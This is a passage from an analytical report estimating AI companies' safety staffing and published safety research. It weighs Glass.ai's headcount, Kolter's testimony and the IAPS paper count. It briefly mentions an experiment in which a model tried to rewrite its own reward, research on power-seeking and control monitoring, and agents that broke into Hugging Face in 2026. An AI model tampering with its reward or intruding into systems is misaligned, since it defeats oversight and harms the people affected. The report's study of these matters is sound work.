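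Her testimony is good evidence that an offer of reassignment does not always preserve the work. She gave it under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to challenge it. But she could describe only her own search in detail, and colleagues with different interests may have found suitable jobs. Brundage, who led her team, wrote when he left that he expected to have more impact and more freedom to publish outside the company, and that OpenAI had offered to support his work.

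The Mendocino Voice reported that OpenAI also told Campbell at the end of 2024 that it would disband Superalignment. This is probably wrong, because reports from the time show that OpenAI had already disbanded the team in May 2024. Either Campbell or the reporter seems to have combined the two events.

Helen Toner, a safety researcher and former board member, testified that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News. This statement bears on what the company owed its founders and donors, but it does not help estimate how many people worked on safety.

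### The firings and departures of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They worked on teams focused on safety and on making models follow human intentions, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

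OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It also claimed a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in public, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator examining the breach, and that talking to METR was part of his job, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

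*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Hindustan Times article, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. According to the article, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled.

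Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak, but privacy-conscious people also use them routinely. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers also denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's new model designs.

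Three people would be a tenth of a group of 30, the size Kokotajlo counted, but less than 0.1% of OpenAI's reported 4,500 employees. The indirect effect, which a headcount would not show, could be larger if their former colleagues became afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders, as the three feared.

Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, equal to two people for a year. TheZvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements still fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

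David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with major models, resigned after the firings. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint was about culture and speed, so it does not show that too few people worked on safety. He would count as safety staff only under the broad definition, unless reporting on AGI risks is considered part of AGI safety.

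Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten executives and senior staff, besides Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026. Three of them worked on safety, ethics or the long-term future (Heidecke, Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics), and the other seven worked in sales, marketing, operations, engineering and research. Including Robinson, four of the 11 people who left had safety or related jobs, a far larger share than safety staff could plausibly make up of OpenAI's workforce. But a journalist chose those names for an article about a safety departure, and the list leaves out Agarwal, so it cannot show whether safety staff as a whole were leaving faster than their colleagues.

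## The Glass.ai count of safety staff at four companies

Kokotajlo could count only his own former colleagues, so his numbers do not show whether OpenAI had more or fewer safety staff than its rivals. For a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai applied one method to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees across the four companies, or 3.4%.

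### How Glass.ai counted

Olson first asked the companies for staff numbers, but they declined. Glass.ai then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, according to the copy of the column in Mint. This work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. This definition of safety is broader than Kokotajlo's, so the 3.4% is not comparable with the 1.6% that his count implies for OpenAI in mid-2024.

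Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety staff to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It can't have included everyone with a generic title, because AI companies give the same title to people who build models and people who test them. Presumably it looked for other clues, such as a paper or a line in a profile, but Olson did not explain how it decided.

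A job advertisement from xAI shows why safety staff are hard to count. In early 2026 the company was looking for a "member of the technical staff" to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Whoever got the job might list only that title on LinkedIn, so Glass.ai could easily have missed them. If Glass.ai found them, they would count as safety staff under its broad definition but not as AGI safety staff.

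The count also includes bug bounty participants, most of whom are outsiders who report a flaw now and then, so they do not belong among the 11,000 employees. Olson described all 373 people as working full time on safety, which is hard to reconcile with including them. She did not give the number of fellows or bounty participants, but if there were 50 of them and none were employees, the share would fall from 3.4% to 2.9%.

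### Figures for each company

Olson's text gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 people. That leaves 254 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together.

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI alongside Glass.ai's total. The 200 is probably not Glass.ai's number, because Mentat notes that the column's figures were behind a paywall, and the same number came up at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified there that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a copy of The Verge's live updates. Most press coverage of the trial included no count of safety staff.

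Kolter listed the groups he had in mind:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- Preparedness
- alignment, which helps train models to follow human values
- model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave
- other teams that focus on investigations

He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The live update does not make clear whether the 200 includes those teams.

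His figure is probably the best available for OpenAI's safety staff in the broad sense, because he oversees their work and gave the figure under oath. But he had a reason to prefer a high number, since OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. "Work on safety" could also include people who spend only part of their week on it.

At xAI, the team in charge of preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had just two or three people for most of 2025. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, attributed this to two people familiar with the team and contrasted it with the "dozens" on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. A few senior leaders at xAI shared other responsibilities for preventing widespread harm, and three of them announced in early December that they were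 leaving.

Even that tiny number depends on the date of the count and who was included. After its chatbot Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people, xAI began recruiting for its safety team, so Glass.ai may have found more than three people there by March. Musk's social network X had its own safety teams, which had repeatedly warned managers about such images. Members of those teams arguably did more to prevent harm from Grok than most xAI employees, but a count of xAI would include them only if it treated the two businesses as one. xAI also had hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled Grok's outputs. Counting them as employees but not as safety staff would lower xAI's share further.

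There is no separate figure for Google DeepMind, so it can only be estimated from the others. If Glass.ai had found all 200 of the people Kolter counted at OpenAI, it would have found 54 at DeepMind and xAI combined. Even if all 54 worked at DeepMind, they would make up little more than 1% of its workforce, which Olson put at about 4,000. That is a small share for a count that included security staff and temporary fellows, so it is more likely that Glass.ai missed some of OpenAI's 200, some of DeepMind's safety staff, or both.

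| Company | Safety staff | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | Glass.ai |
| OpenAI | about 200 | Kolter |
| xAI | 2 or 3 for most of 2025 | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | – | – |
| All four | 373 | Glass.ai |

The rows come from different counts and should not add up to the total.

### Errors in each direction

Some safety researchers have no public profile, or have one that gives only an employer and a generic title. A crawl will miss most of them unless they are named on a paper or a company web page. It will also miss part-time safety work, which is correct if the aim is to count full-time staff.

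Glass.ai also probably divided a staff count from profiles by a headcount from press reports, as The Information did for former Meta staff. Revelio Labs' profile-based counts for early 2026 give 8,532 people at OpenAI and imply about 4,100 at Anthropic, so those two companies alone would exceed 11,000. Glass.ai's total is much closer to the headcounts in press reports. If it did mix the two sources, each safety employee it missed lowered the share.

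A crawl can also overcount by picking up outdated profiles of people who have left. It can misclassify security specialists, because a profile may not show whether they protect a company's models from theft or its office laptops from viruses. Generic job titles could make the count too high or too low, depending on how readily Glass.ai treated a passing mention of safety as evidence of a safety job.

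The count is probably too low, given the comparison with Kolter's figure and because Glass.ai seems likely to have missed more people than it wrongly included. But only a very large undercount would change the general picture. If Glass.ai found only half of the real safety staff, the true share would be 6.8%. For the share to be 10%, Glass.ai would have to have missed about 730 people, or two in every three safety staff.

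### Dividing by different headcounts

Glass.ai's number for OpenAI is unknown, so the company's share can only be estimated as a range. The numerator is at most 254, which assumes Glass.ai found nobody at DeepMind or xAI. It would be 135 if Glass.ai found as many people at DeepMind as at Anthropic and none at xAI. Kolter's figure of 200 falls between the two.

| OpenAI headcount | 135 safety staff | 200 safety staff | 254 safety staff |
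|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 (*Financial Times*, March 2026) | 3.0% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 8,532 (Revelio Labs, first quarter of 2026) | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 8,000 (OpenAI's plan for the end of 2026) | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The 4.4% figure is the best estimate for spring 2026, because many of Revelio's profiles seem to belong to people OpenAI does not employ.

The last row shows what would happen if OpenAI reached its hiring target without adding any safety staff. To keep safety staff at 4.4% of its workforce, the company would need about 356 of them by December, so 156 of its 3,500 new employees would have to work on safety. OpenAI planned to expand across every function, according to Evans (2026), who relayed the *Financial Times* report in his technology newsletter. Safety could therefore grow too, but other departments are competing for the same places. Epoch AI found that the proportion of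 OpenAI's job openings in sales and related work rose from 18% to 28% in a year. If 28% of the new employees took such jobs, that would be 980 people. At Anthropic, the proportion rose from 17% to 31% over the same period.

Anthropic's share is just as sensitive to the total headcount used, and that figure determines whether the company looks different from its rivals. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post, put the company at about 1,500 employees in March 2026 but gave no source. Anthropic's listing documents suggest that this was far too low. If the company grew at a steady rate from the roughly 940 employees it reported for the end of 2024 to the 5,300 it reported for September 2026, it had about 3,100 when Olson's column appeared.

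| Anthropic headcount, March 2026 | Anthropic's safety share | Safety share at the other three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (Intelligibberish) | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| 3,100 (steady growth between the filed figures) | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The last column divides the remaining 254 people by the rest of the 11,000. Anthropic employs about three times as many safety staff per employee as its rivals if we use the blog's headcount of 1,500, but almost all of that lead disappears with the better estimate of 3,100. Anthropic may have had fewer than 3,100 people in March, and so a somewhat higher share of safety staff, if it grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. But to have had only 1,500, it would have needed to more than triple its staff in six months.

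An Anthropic headcount of 3,100 also raises doubts about Glass.ai's total of "more than 11,000". Adding 4,500 people at OpenAI and about 4,000 at DeepMind gives about 11,600, before counting xAI. "More than 11,000" allows for that, but Glass.ai may have used headcounts that were several months old. Because these companies were growing fast, an old total would make the safety share look higher than it was.

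### What the companies replied

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to provide their own figures. xAI did not respond to her emails.

Anthropic gave the most specific reply. The company told her that every major team works on safety, and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people have reducing the risks of advanced AI as their "day job". The second claim is the stronger objection, because Glass.ai was trying to find people whose day job is safety, and Anthropic was saying that it had missed a substantial number of them. The first could mean only that many engineers think about safety from time to time, which would not make a full-time count wrong.

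OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. A DeepMind spokeswoman said the company had "an extensive team" contributing to safety and that safety had always been a top priority. A team of 200 would be large for a research group but small for a company of 4,500. Because "large" and "extensive" have no agreed size, outsiders cannot disprove either statement.

The companies had some reason not to give a number. It would have depended on how they defined safety staff, and critics could have called a low number neglect and a high one padding. A company could have answered that objection by publishing its definition with the number. Kolter did roughly this in court when he named the teams behind his figure of 200, with no obvious harm to OpenAI.

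Olson concluded from the silence that safety might not be the priority the companies claim. That inference is weak on its own because, as she acknowledged, AI companies are secretive about most things, including how they build their models and which data they train them on. Their refusal still means they can't expect outsiders to accept a higher number on trust.

Olson also argued that a company's spending is the real measure of its commitment, and pointed out that one person was the main writer of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page set of moral guidelines for its AI system Claude. In another of her examples, a core team of about a dozen people, equal to about 0.3% of DeepMind's present workforce, did most of the company's work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. She used the example to argue that companies get outsized praise for small humanitarian projects, but it is also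 a reason not to rely on headcount, because it shows that a small team can produce important research if it has good people and enough compute.

She wrote that nuclear energy, aviation and pharmaceuticals built their safety regimes over decades, often after catastrophic failures, but she did not give the share of employees in those industries who work on safety. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether 3.4% is unusually low for a dangerous technology.

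### Counting the whole field

Glass.ai's count of 373 people covered only four companies, and many others work on AI safety at universities, non-profits and government bodies. The image of a single flight encouraged a misunderstanding of the figure, and Intelligibberish wrongly presented the 373 as everyone in the industry whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a census published on two online forums, covers more organisations. It counts about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance. The same author's census for 2022 counted 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Technical work doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold, although part of the increase could come from a more complete list of organisations.

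The census in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 FTEs at OpenAI, far below the figures from Glass.ai and Kolter, and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 technical safety FTEs worldwide. On these figures, OpenAI has 2.5% of the world's technical safety researchers, as many as David Krueger's academic group at Cambridge.

The count of 15 is close to Kokotajlo's 16 for August 2024, but the agreement is less reassuring because the two numbers may not be independent. Anyone estimating OpenAI's safety staff in 2025 would probably have seen his widely reported count.

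The census is weakest on companies. Its author used their research agendas and publications to estimate how many full-time people the work would require, counting only teams dedicated to technical safety or interpretability. This misses people who work on safety occasionally, as the author acknowledged, and people whose work the company does not publish. The chilling effect on publishing that Kokotajlo described would make the estimate for OpenAI in particular too low. A reader also questioned the small numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind, and the author agreed they could be too low because both companies had been growing rapidly.

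Other readers thought the census overcounted safety staff at some non-profits and universities. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* worked at CFI, a research centre listed with 25 FTEs, and estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the most powerful AI. That would reduce CFI's count to about six, a drop of 19, which is more than the census lists for all of OpenAI. The commenter also objected that the census included DeepMind but left out other companies with safety or governance teams. The technical table does list OpenAI, so the commenter was either mistaken on that point or referring to an earlier version.

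### Why the counts do not match

The counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they measure different groups.

| Count | Date | Who counts as safety staff | Number at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman | August 2024 | people focused on AGI safety | about 16 |
| Field census | 2025 | full-time equivalents in technical safety research | 15 |
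| Siddiqui and colleagues | 2025 | staff on teams like xAI's, which tries to prevent major harms | dozens |
| Kolter, in The Verge Today | spring 2026 | five kinds of team, from alignment to investigations | about 200 |
| Glass.ai | March 2026 | anyone who seems to do safety-related work, including security | at most 254 |

OpenAI's growth explains only a little of the gap. Its reported headcount rose about four and a half times between mid-2024 and March 2026, so a group of 16 that grew at the same rate would have reached about 72. The other 128 people in Kolter's count must come mostly from the wider definition or from safety hiring that outpaced the rest of the company. The census makes faster safety hiring less likely, because its 2025 estimate shows no growth.

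Every count includes researchers looking for ways to control superhuman AI, except possibly the one in the *Washington Post*. Kolter's count includes people who write the Model Spec, and Glass.ai's probably does too, but the census does not. Only Glass.ai's count could include outsiders who report flaws through a bug bounty.

The definition of safety staff affects OpenAI's safety share much more than the choice of total headcount does. Using Revelio's headcount instead of the reported one roughly halves the share. Replacing Kolter's count of 200 safety staff with the census's 15 divides it by about 13, from 4.4% to 0.3% of 4,500 employees. Ranking companies would require the same definition for each, which only Glass.ai attempted. But its method favours companies whose staff keep detailed public profiles, and Olson's text gives a company figure only for Anthropic.

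## The IAPS count of safety papers at three companies

Published papers are another way to compare companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), who all worked at the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used the same rules to count papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024, or about 31 a year from the three companies together.

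Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway, so they were more interested in the papers' topics than in which company published the most.

### Which papers count

Delaney and colleagues defined safe AI development as technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This is somewhat wider than AGI safety because it includes misuse, but much narrower than the broad definition. They excluded work on fixing models after release, technical research that supports regulation, and the use of AI to strengthen society's defences. OpenAI's later $1 billion for cyberdefence would therefore fall outside their definition.

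IAPS also counted a paper only if one of the companies had published it on its website or the first author had named one of them as an employer. For the period before April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, IAPS counted only DeepMind's papers.

The IAPS researchers read the posts on the three companies' websites and followed any links to research. They also wrote a program to search arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, for papers with certain safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read each paper's title and abstract to decide whether it was relevant, and turned to the full text when unsure.

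Delaney and colleagues drew up 11 research areas from earlier surveys of the field and advice from experts. They put each paper in the area that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices. Assigning each paper to only one area avoids counting it twice, but it makes the counts for small areas unreliable. For example, they say an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward is research on power-seeking that overlaps with *model organisms*, simple AI systems researchers deliberately build to misbehave. Only one paper in the dataset is filed under model organisms, so moving another there would double that area's count.

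### What the companies published

| Area | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | keep models reliable in unusual situations and under attack | 10 | 13% |
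| Safety evaluations | test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | measure and reduce attempts by models to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | make models report what they have actually learned | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | find kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | build misbehaving models and test safety methods on them | 1 | 1% |
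| Multi-agent safety | prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability make up 50 of the 80 papers. The human feedback count is high partly because the category is defined broadly. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that links to the study, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team complained that the category included basically any paper about the later stages of training that mentioned "aligning" something.

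His complaint applies particularly to OpenAI, given how much human feedback contributed to its products. Without the 31 papers, interpretability would make up 39% of the remaining 49, so the definition determines which area appears to dominate.

### Where OpenAI was strong or absent

The study's text gives only one exact count for a company, which is that Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 interpretability papers. The examples Delaney and colleagues discuss still give a fair idea of OpenAI's position.

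OpenAI was probably strongest in human feedback. Its papers there include InstructGPT and a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Delaney told Conmy that he and his colleagues had classified under human feedback a paper on "prover-verifier games", in which OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check.

OpenAI also worked on interpretability. Its researchers used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much smaller model. But Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 papers, so OpenAI and DeepMind wrote at most seven between them.

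None of the three companies had a paper in multi-agent safety or control. OpenAI was probably absent from three more areas:

- In unlearning, Delaney and colleagues mention two recent publications, both from DeepMind, which matches the number in the dataset.
- They credit Anthropic's researchers with pioneering model organisms, so the only paper there is probably Anthropic's.
- In safety by design, Delaney named one of the two papers in the forum discussion, and it came from DeepMind. The other was probably DeepMind's too.

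OpenAI would then have published in only six of the 11 areas. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the other five areas contain five papers in total. One OpenAI paper on unlearning, which might have taken two people a few months, would have removed one of the gaps.

### From 61 papers to 80

The first version of the study included only 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues then found that a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers from arXiv, and they finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024. The old figures can still mislead readers because IAPS's summary page, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describes 61 papers in eight areas and none in three others. The corrected version has papers in nine areas and none in two.

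So the first version had missed almost a quarter of the papers that met its own rules, and had reported no papers in an area that had some. The missing papers were also unevenly spread across areas. The interpretability count rose only from 17 to 19, while the count for all other areas rose from 44 to 61, a 39% increase. Interpretability's share therefore fell from 28% to 24%.

A likely reason is that Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, which the fault in the arXiv search did not affect. Missed papers are therefore more likely to come from companies that rely on arXiv. If the correction added no Anthropic interpretability papers, the company's 12 fell from 20% of the dataset to 15% without any change in what it had published.

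The researchers deserve credit for correcting the count, publishing their code and data, and keeping the original version available. The correction also shows that a precise count can be wrong by a large margin. One forum reader wanted a diagram of how many papers entered and left at each step of the search. This might have exposed the fault earlier, for example by showing that the arXiv search had found suspiciously few papers.

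### What the corrected search still missed

Conmy estimated that the dataset was missing about half of DeepMind's interpretability output for the period. He listed three missing papers and two substantial blog posts, plus two more papers that would qualify if IAPS defined interpretability as loosely as it had defined human feedback.

Delaney replied that most of the papers were missing because their titles lacked the chosen keywords and DeepMind's website did not link to them. He accepted that this was a limitation but declined to add the papers, since doing so for one company would be ad hoc and inconsistent. His decision leaves DeepMind with a known undercount, but it is reasonable if the aim is to compare companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic may also have missing papers that nobody reported.

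Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", which are informal research notes, because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. They did not count DeepMind's blog posts, which Conmy considered to be of comparable standard. Delaney said he was comfortable deferring to each company on what it called a paper, even if DeepMind applied a stricter standard. Under this approach, a company can raise its count by listing its blog posts as papers.

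The zero for multi-agent safety has a similar cause. DeepMind had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, and had a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their search had missed work like this, in some cases because the title contained no keyword or the first author worked elsewhere. A zero in the table therefore means only that the search found no suitable paper.

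### Papers per employee

The three companies differ greatly in size, so the same number of papers can represent very different levels of effort. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which Stein-Perlman compiled partly from the IAPS data, notes that a smaller laboratory should get more credit for the same output. But Stein-Perlman considered company size too hard to measure and did not adjust for it.

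The interpretability counts can be roughly adjusted for headcount. The rates below are this report's own calculations, based on the IAPS counts and headcounts from other sources. Seven of the papers may have come from OpenAI or DeepMind rather than Anthropic, so seven is the maximum for each of those two companies.

| Company | Interpretability papers | Staff | Papers per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
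| Anthropic | at least 12 | about 940 (end of 2024) | at least 12.8 |
| OpenAI | at most 7 | about 1,000 (mid-2024) | at most 7.0 |
| Google DeepMind | at most 7 | about 4,000 (March 2026) | at most 1.8 |

Anthropic still leads under some assumptions that strongly favor DeepMind. Adding all seven papers and posts that Conmy listed would raise DeepMind's maximum to 3.5. If DeepMind also had half as many staff in 2024 as in 2026, its maximum would be 7.0, still well below Anthropic's figure.

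OpenAI's rate depends more on the date of the headcount, because the company grew so fast. With its early 2023 headcount of 375, near the middle of the period, its maximum rate would be 18.7 papers per 1,000 staff. Anthropic was also smaller then, but its rate would fall below OpenAI's maximum only if it had more than 640 employees in early 2023, which is hard to believe when it had about 940 almost two years later.

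Adjusting for size could also change a ranking of all 80 papers. Suppose DeepMind had written 40 of them, Anthropic 25 and OpenAI 15. On the same headcounts, DeepMind would have dropped from first to last, with 10 papers per 1,000 staff, compared with 15 at OpenAI and 27 at Anthropic.

Total staff is an imperfect denominator. Google's other divisions handle much of DeepMind's sales, while Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own salespeople, so dividing by researchers would probably make DeepMind look even worse. DeepMind also gained many of its staff in the April 2023 merger, and the study excludes what most of them had published before then.

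Dividing the paper count by safety staff would measure how much each safety researcher publishes, not how much of the company works on safety. A company with five prolific safety researchers and 5,000 other employees would score very well. The field census would be a particularly bad source of staff numbers here, because its estimates are already based partly on publications.

### Why papers misstate effort

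Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. A paper on making models resist attack may help attackers defeat the defence, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies did more robustness research than appeared in the ten papers on it. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and publishing it would then help competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Some research also stays private because writing a paper takes time.

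A company's publication policy can change the count even if its research stays the same. The chilling effect that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI would lower the count, while a company that wants a reputation for safety may raise it by encouraging its safety researchers to publish more.

The count also depends on how a company releases its research. OpenAI publishes *system cards*, safety reports that accompany its major models and can require months of testing. Delaney and colleagues excluded research that companies released in forms other than papers, so a count like theirs captures almost none of this work. Suppose two companies each complete 20 safety projects of the same size. One publishes all 20 as papers, while the other publishes eight as papers and six as blog posts and keeps six private. The first company's count would be two and a half times the second's.

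Joint authorship is another source of error. While working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo co-wrote a 2023 paper on whether language models can know facts about their own situation. Its first author, Lukas Berglund, did not work at OpenAI, so the paper could count for OpenAI only if the company's website linked to it. But giving every co-author's employer full credit would exaggerate the contribution of a company whose researcher had only advised a university team. Dividing credit equally among a paper's authors would be fairer, although someone who ran every experiment would still get the same credit as someone who read a draft. Stein-Perlman mostly ignored collaborations and called this approach "pretty bad".

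Papers also vary greatly in how much work they take. A paper that takes ten people a year requires 60 times as much work as one that takes two people a month, but each counts as one. These differences might average out over thousands of papers, but they are a serious problem in a dataset of 80, and a worse one in a research area with three.

The papers also vary in quality. Stein-Perlman wanted AI safety researchers to score each paper to compare the companies' output by value, but gave up because suitable scorers seemed hard to find. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on the IAPS study, argued that counting papers was not a good strategy at all. He was replying to a reader who took the small number of company papers as evidence that most safety research happened elsewhere. Greenblatt thought outside research was competitive with the companies' work and had probably produced more safety progress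 in total, but he based this on his view of its quality.

The count also lags behind the research, because papers usually appear months after the work is done. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, but papers from June and July could still describe its members' earlier work. The count ends in July 2024, so it will show little of the effect of that year's departures.

Most of these problems make a company's count too low, but by different amounts at different companies, so multiplying every total by the same number would not correct for them.

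### What companies gain from safety research

Because some research stays private, Delaney and colleagues also considered companies' incentives to pursue each area: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful models. They left out the values of a company's leaders and staff because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research area, and because values might matter less as the financial stakes grew.

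Human feedback makes chatbots less likely to embarrass a company or break the law, and much more helpful to customers. Among human feedback methods, IAPS expected companies to prefer those that already worked over speculative ones such as debate.

Companies have weaker and more mixed incentives to work on interpretability. It can help them hire technical staff and may lead to better models, but few customers notice it. Companies might also fear that progress would encourage governments to demand explanations of models' decisions. Delaney and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's large output could reflect its values and history. This explanation is awkward for their approach because it attributes the clearest difference between the companies to a factor they had left out.

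Companies have a strong incentive to research safety evaluations because they need tests to satisfy regulators, but they benefit from tests that their models can pass. Outside testers who depend on the companies for work may also be lenient. More papers on evaluations would therefore not necessarily mean better protection. Delaney and colleagues wanted governments and philanthropists to support this research regardless of how much the companies did.

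They were most worried about three areas that had few papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

- Research on model organisms could alarm the public, encourage regulation and increase a company's legal liability if it later failed to fix a danger that it had demonstrated.
- In multi-agent safety, it may be hard to tell which developer to blame when systems from several companies cause harm together.
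- Safety by design is a long-term bet, and companies have invested heavily in the current kind of AI.

Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, later called on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

The argument about model organisms is open to doubt because, as one forum reader pointed out, the effect on regulation depends on what the experiments find. If researchers tried hard to produce a misbehaving model and failed, that would be some evidence that alignment is easier than feared, and would weaken the case for regulation.

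The same reader asked why control was not on the list, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have few incentives to study it. Delaney and colleagues had predicted somewhat more research on control, mainly because they saw no conflict between it and companies' interests. For OpenAI, this prediction has been fairly accurate. The company expanded its monitoring in 2026, and that monitoring relies on AI reviewers, as does a control method in which a trusted, weaker model checks the work of a more capable one.

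The reasoning about multi-agent safety is less convincing now. The group of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which developer was responsible. A company that runs many agents of its own has a strong commercial reason to study how they behave together.

### Extensions after July 2024

Stein-Perlman's list, which covers 2023 and 2024, is the closest continuation of the IAPS dataset. It is better suited to a narrow count of safety research because it concentrates on work relevant to catastrophic risk and is more selective, though it also includes valuable research that did not appear as a paper. Stein-Perlman described the spreadsheet as unreliable and its inclusion rules as somewhat inconsistent, so a change from the IAPS figures to the list's could easily come from the different rules.

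For *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) assembled 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. They combined records from OpenAlex, a database of research publications, with papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for which they credit the IAPS study. They cover a broader range of safety and reliability research than IAPS did, so their totals cannot simply extend the IAPS count of 80. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* also covers 2025, but it estimates safety's share of everything the companies list as research.

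## Safety as a share of all published research

Delaney and colleagues at IAPS counted safety papers but not the companies' other research, so their data can't show what share of OpenAI's published research is about safety. Two later studies counted both. In April 2025, Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI (12.5%) as safety and reliability research. In January 2026, *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, an analysis on a personal website, reported that the safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic.

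Neither study gives a dependable percentage for OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues report the company's safety papers only in a chart, which omits the number for any category with fewer than ten papers. The OpenAI trend in the other study is based on 59 blog posts over ten years.

### What Strauss and colleagues counted

Strauss and colleagues compared research from 2020 to early 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research by six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" and "foundation model". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they also used the companies' websites. They counted everything Anthropic and OpenAI published there as generative AI research, including research blog posts, except for system cards, product promotion and posts that only repeated a paper.

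These rules treat the companies differently. A DeepMind paper about robots counts only if it contains one of the search terms, while an OpenAI post about robots counts automatically. This probably makes OpenAI's total a little too large, and its safety share too low, compared with DeepMind's. "Google DeepMind" in this study means all of Google, including people who work on screening advertisements. Meta's total is probably too low because nobody collected papers from its website.

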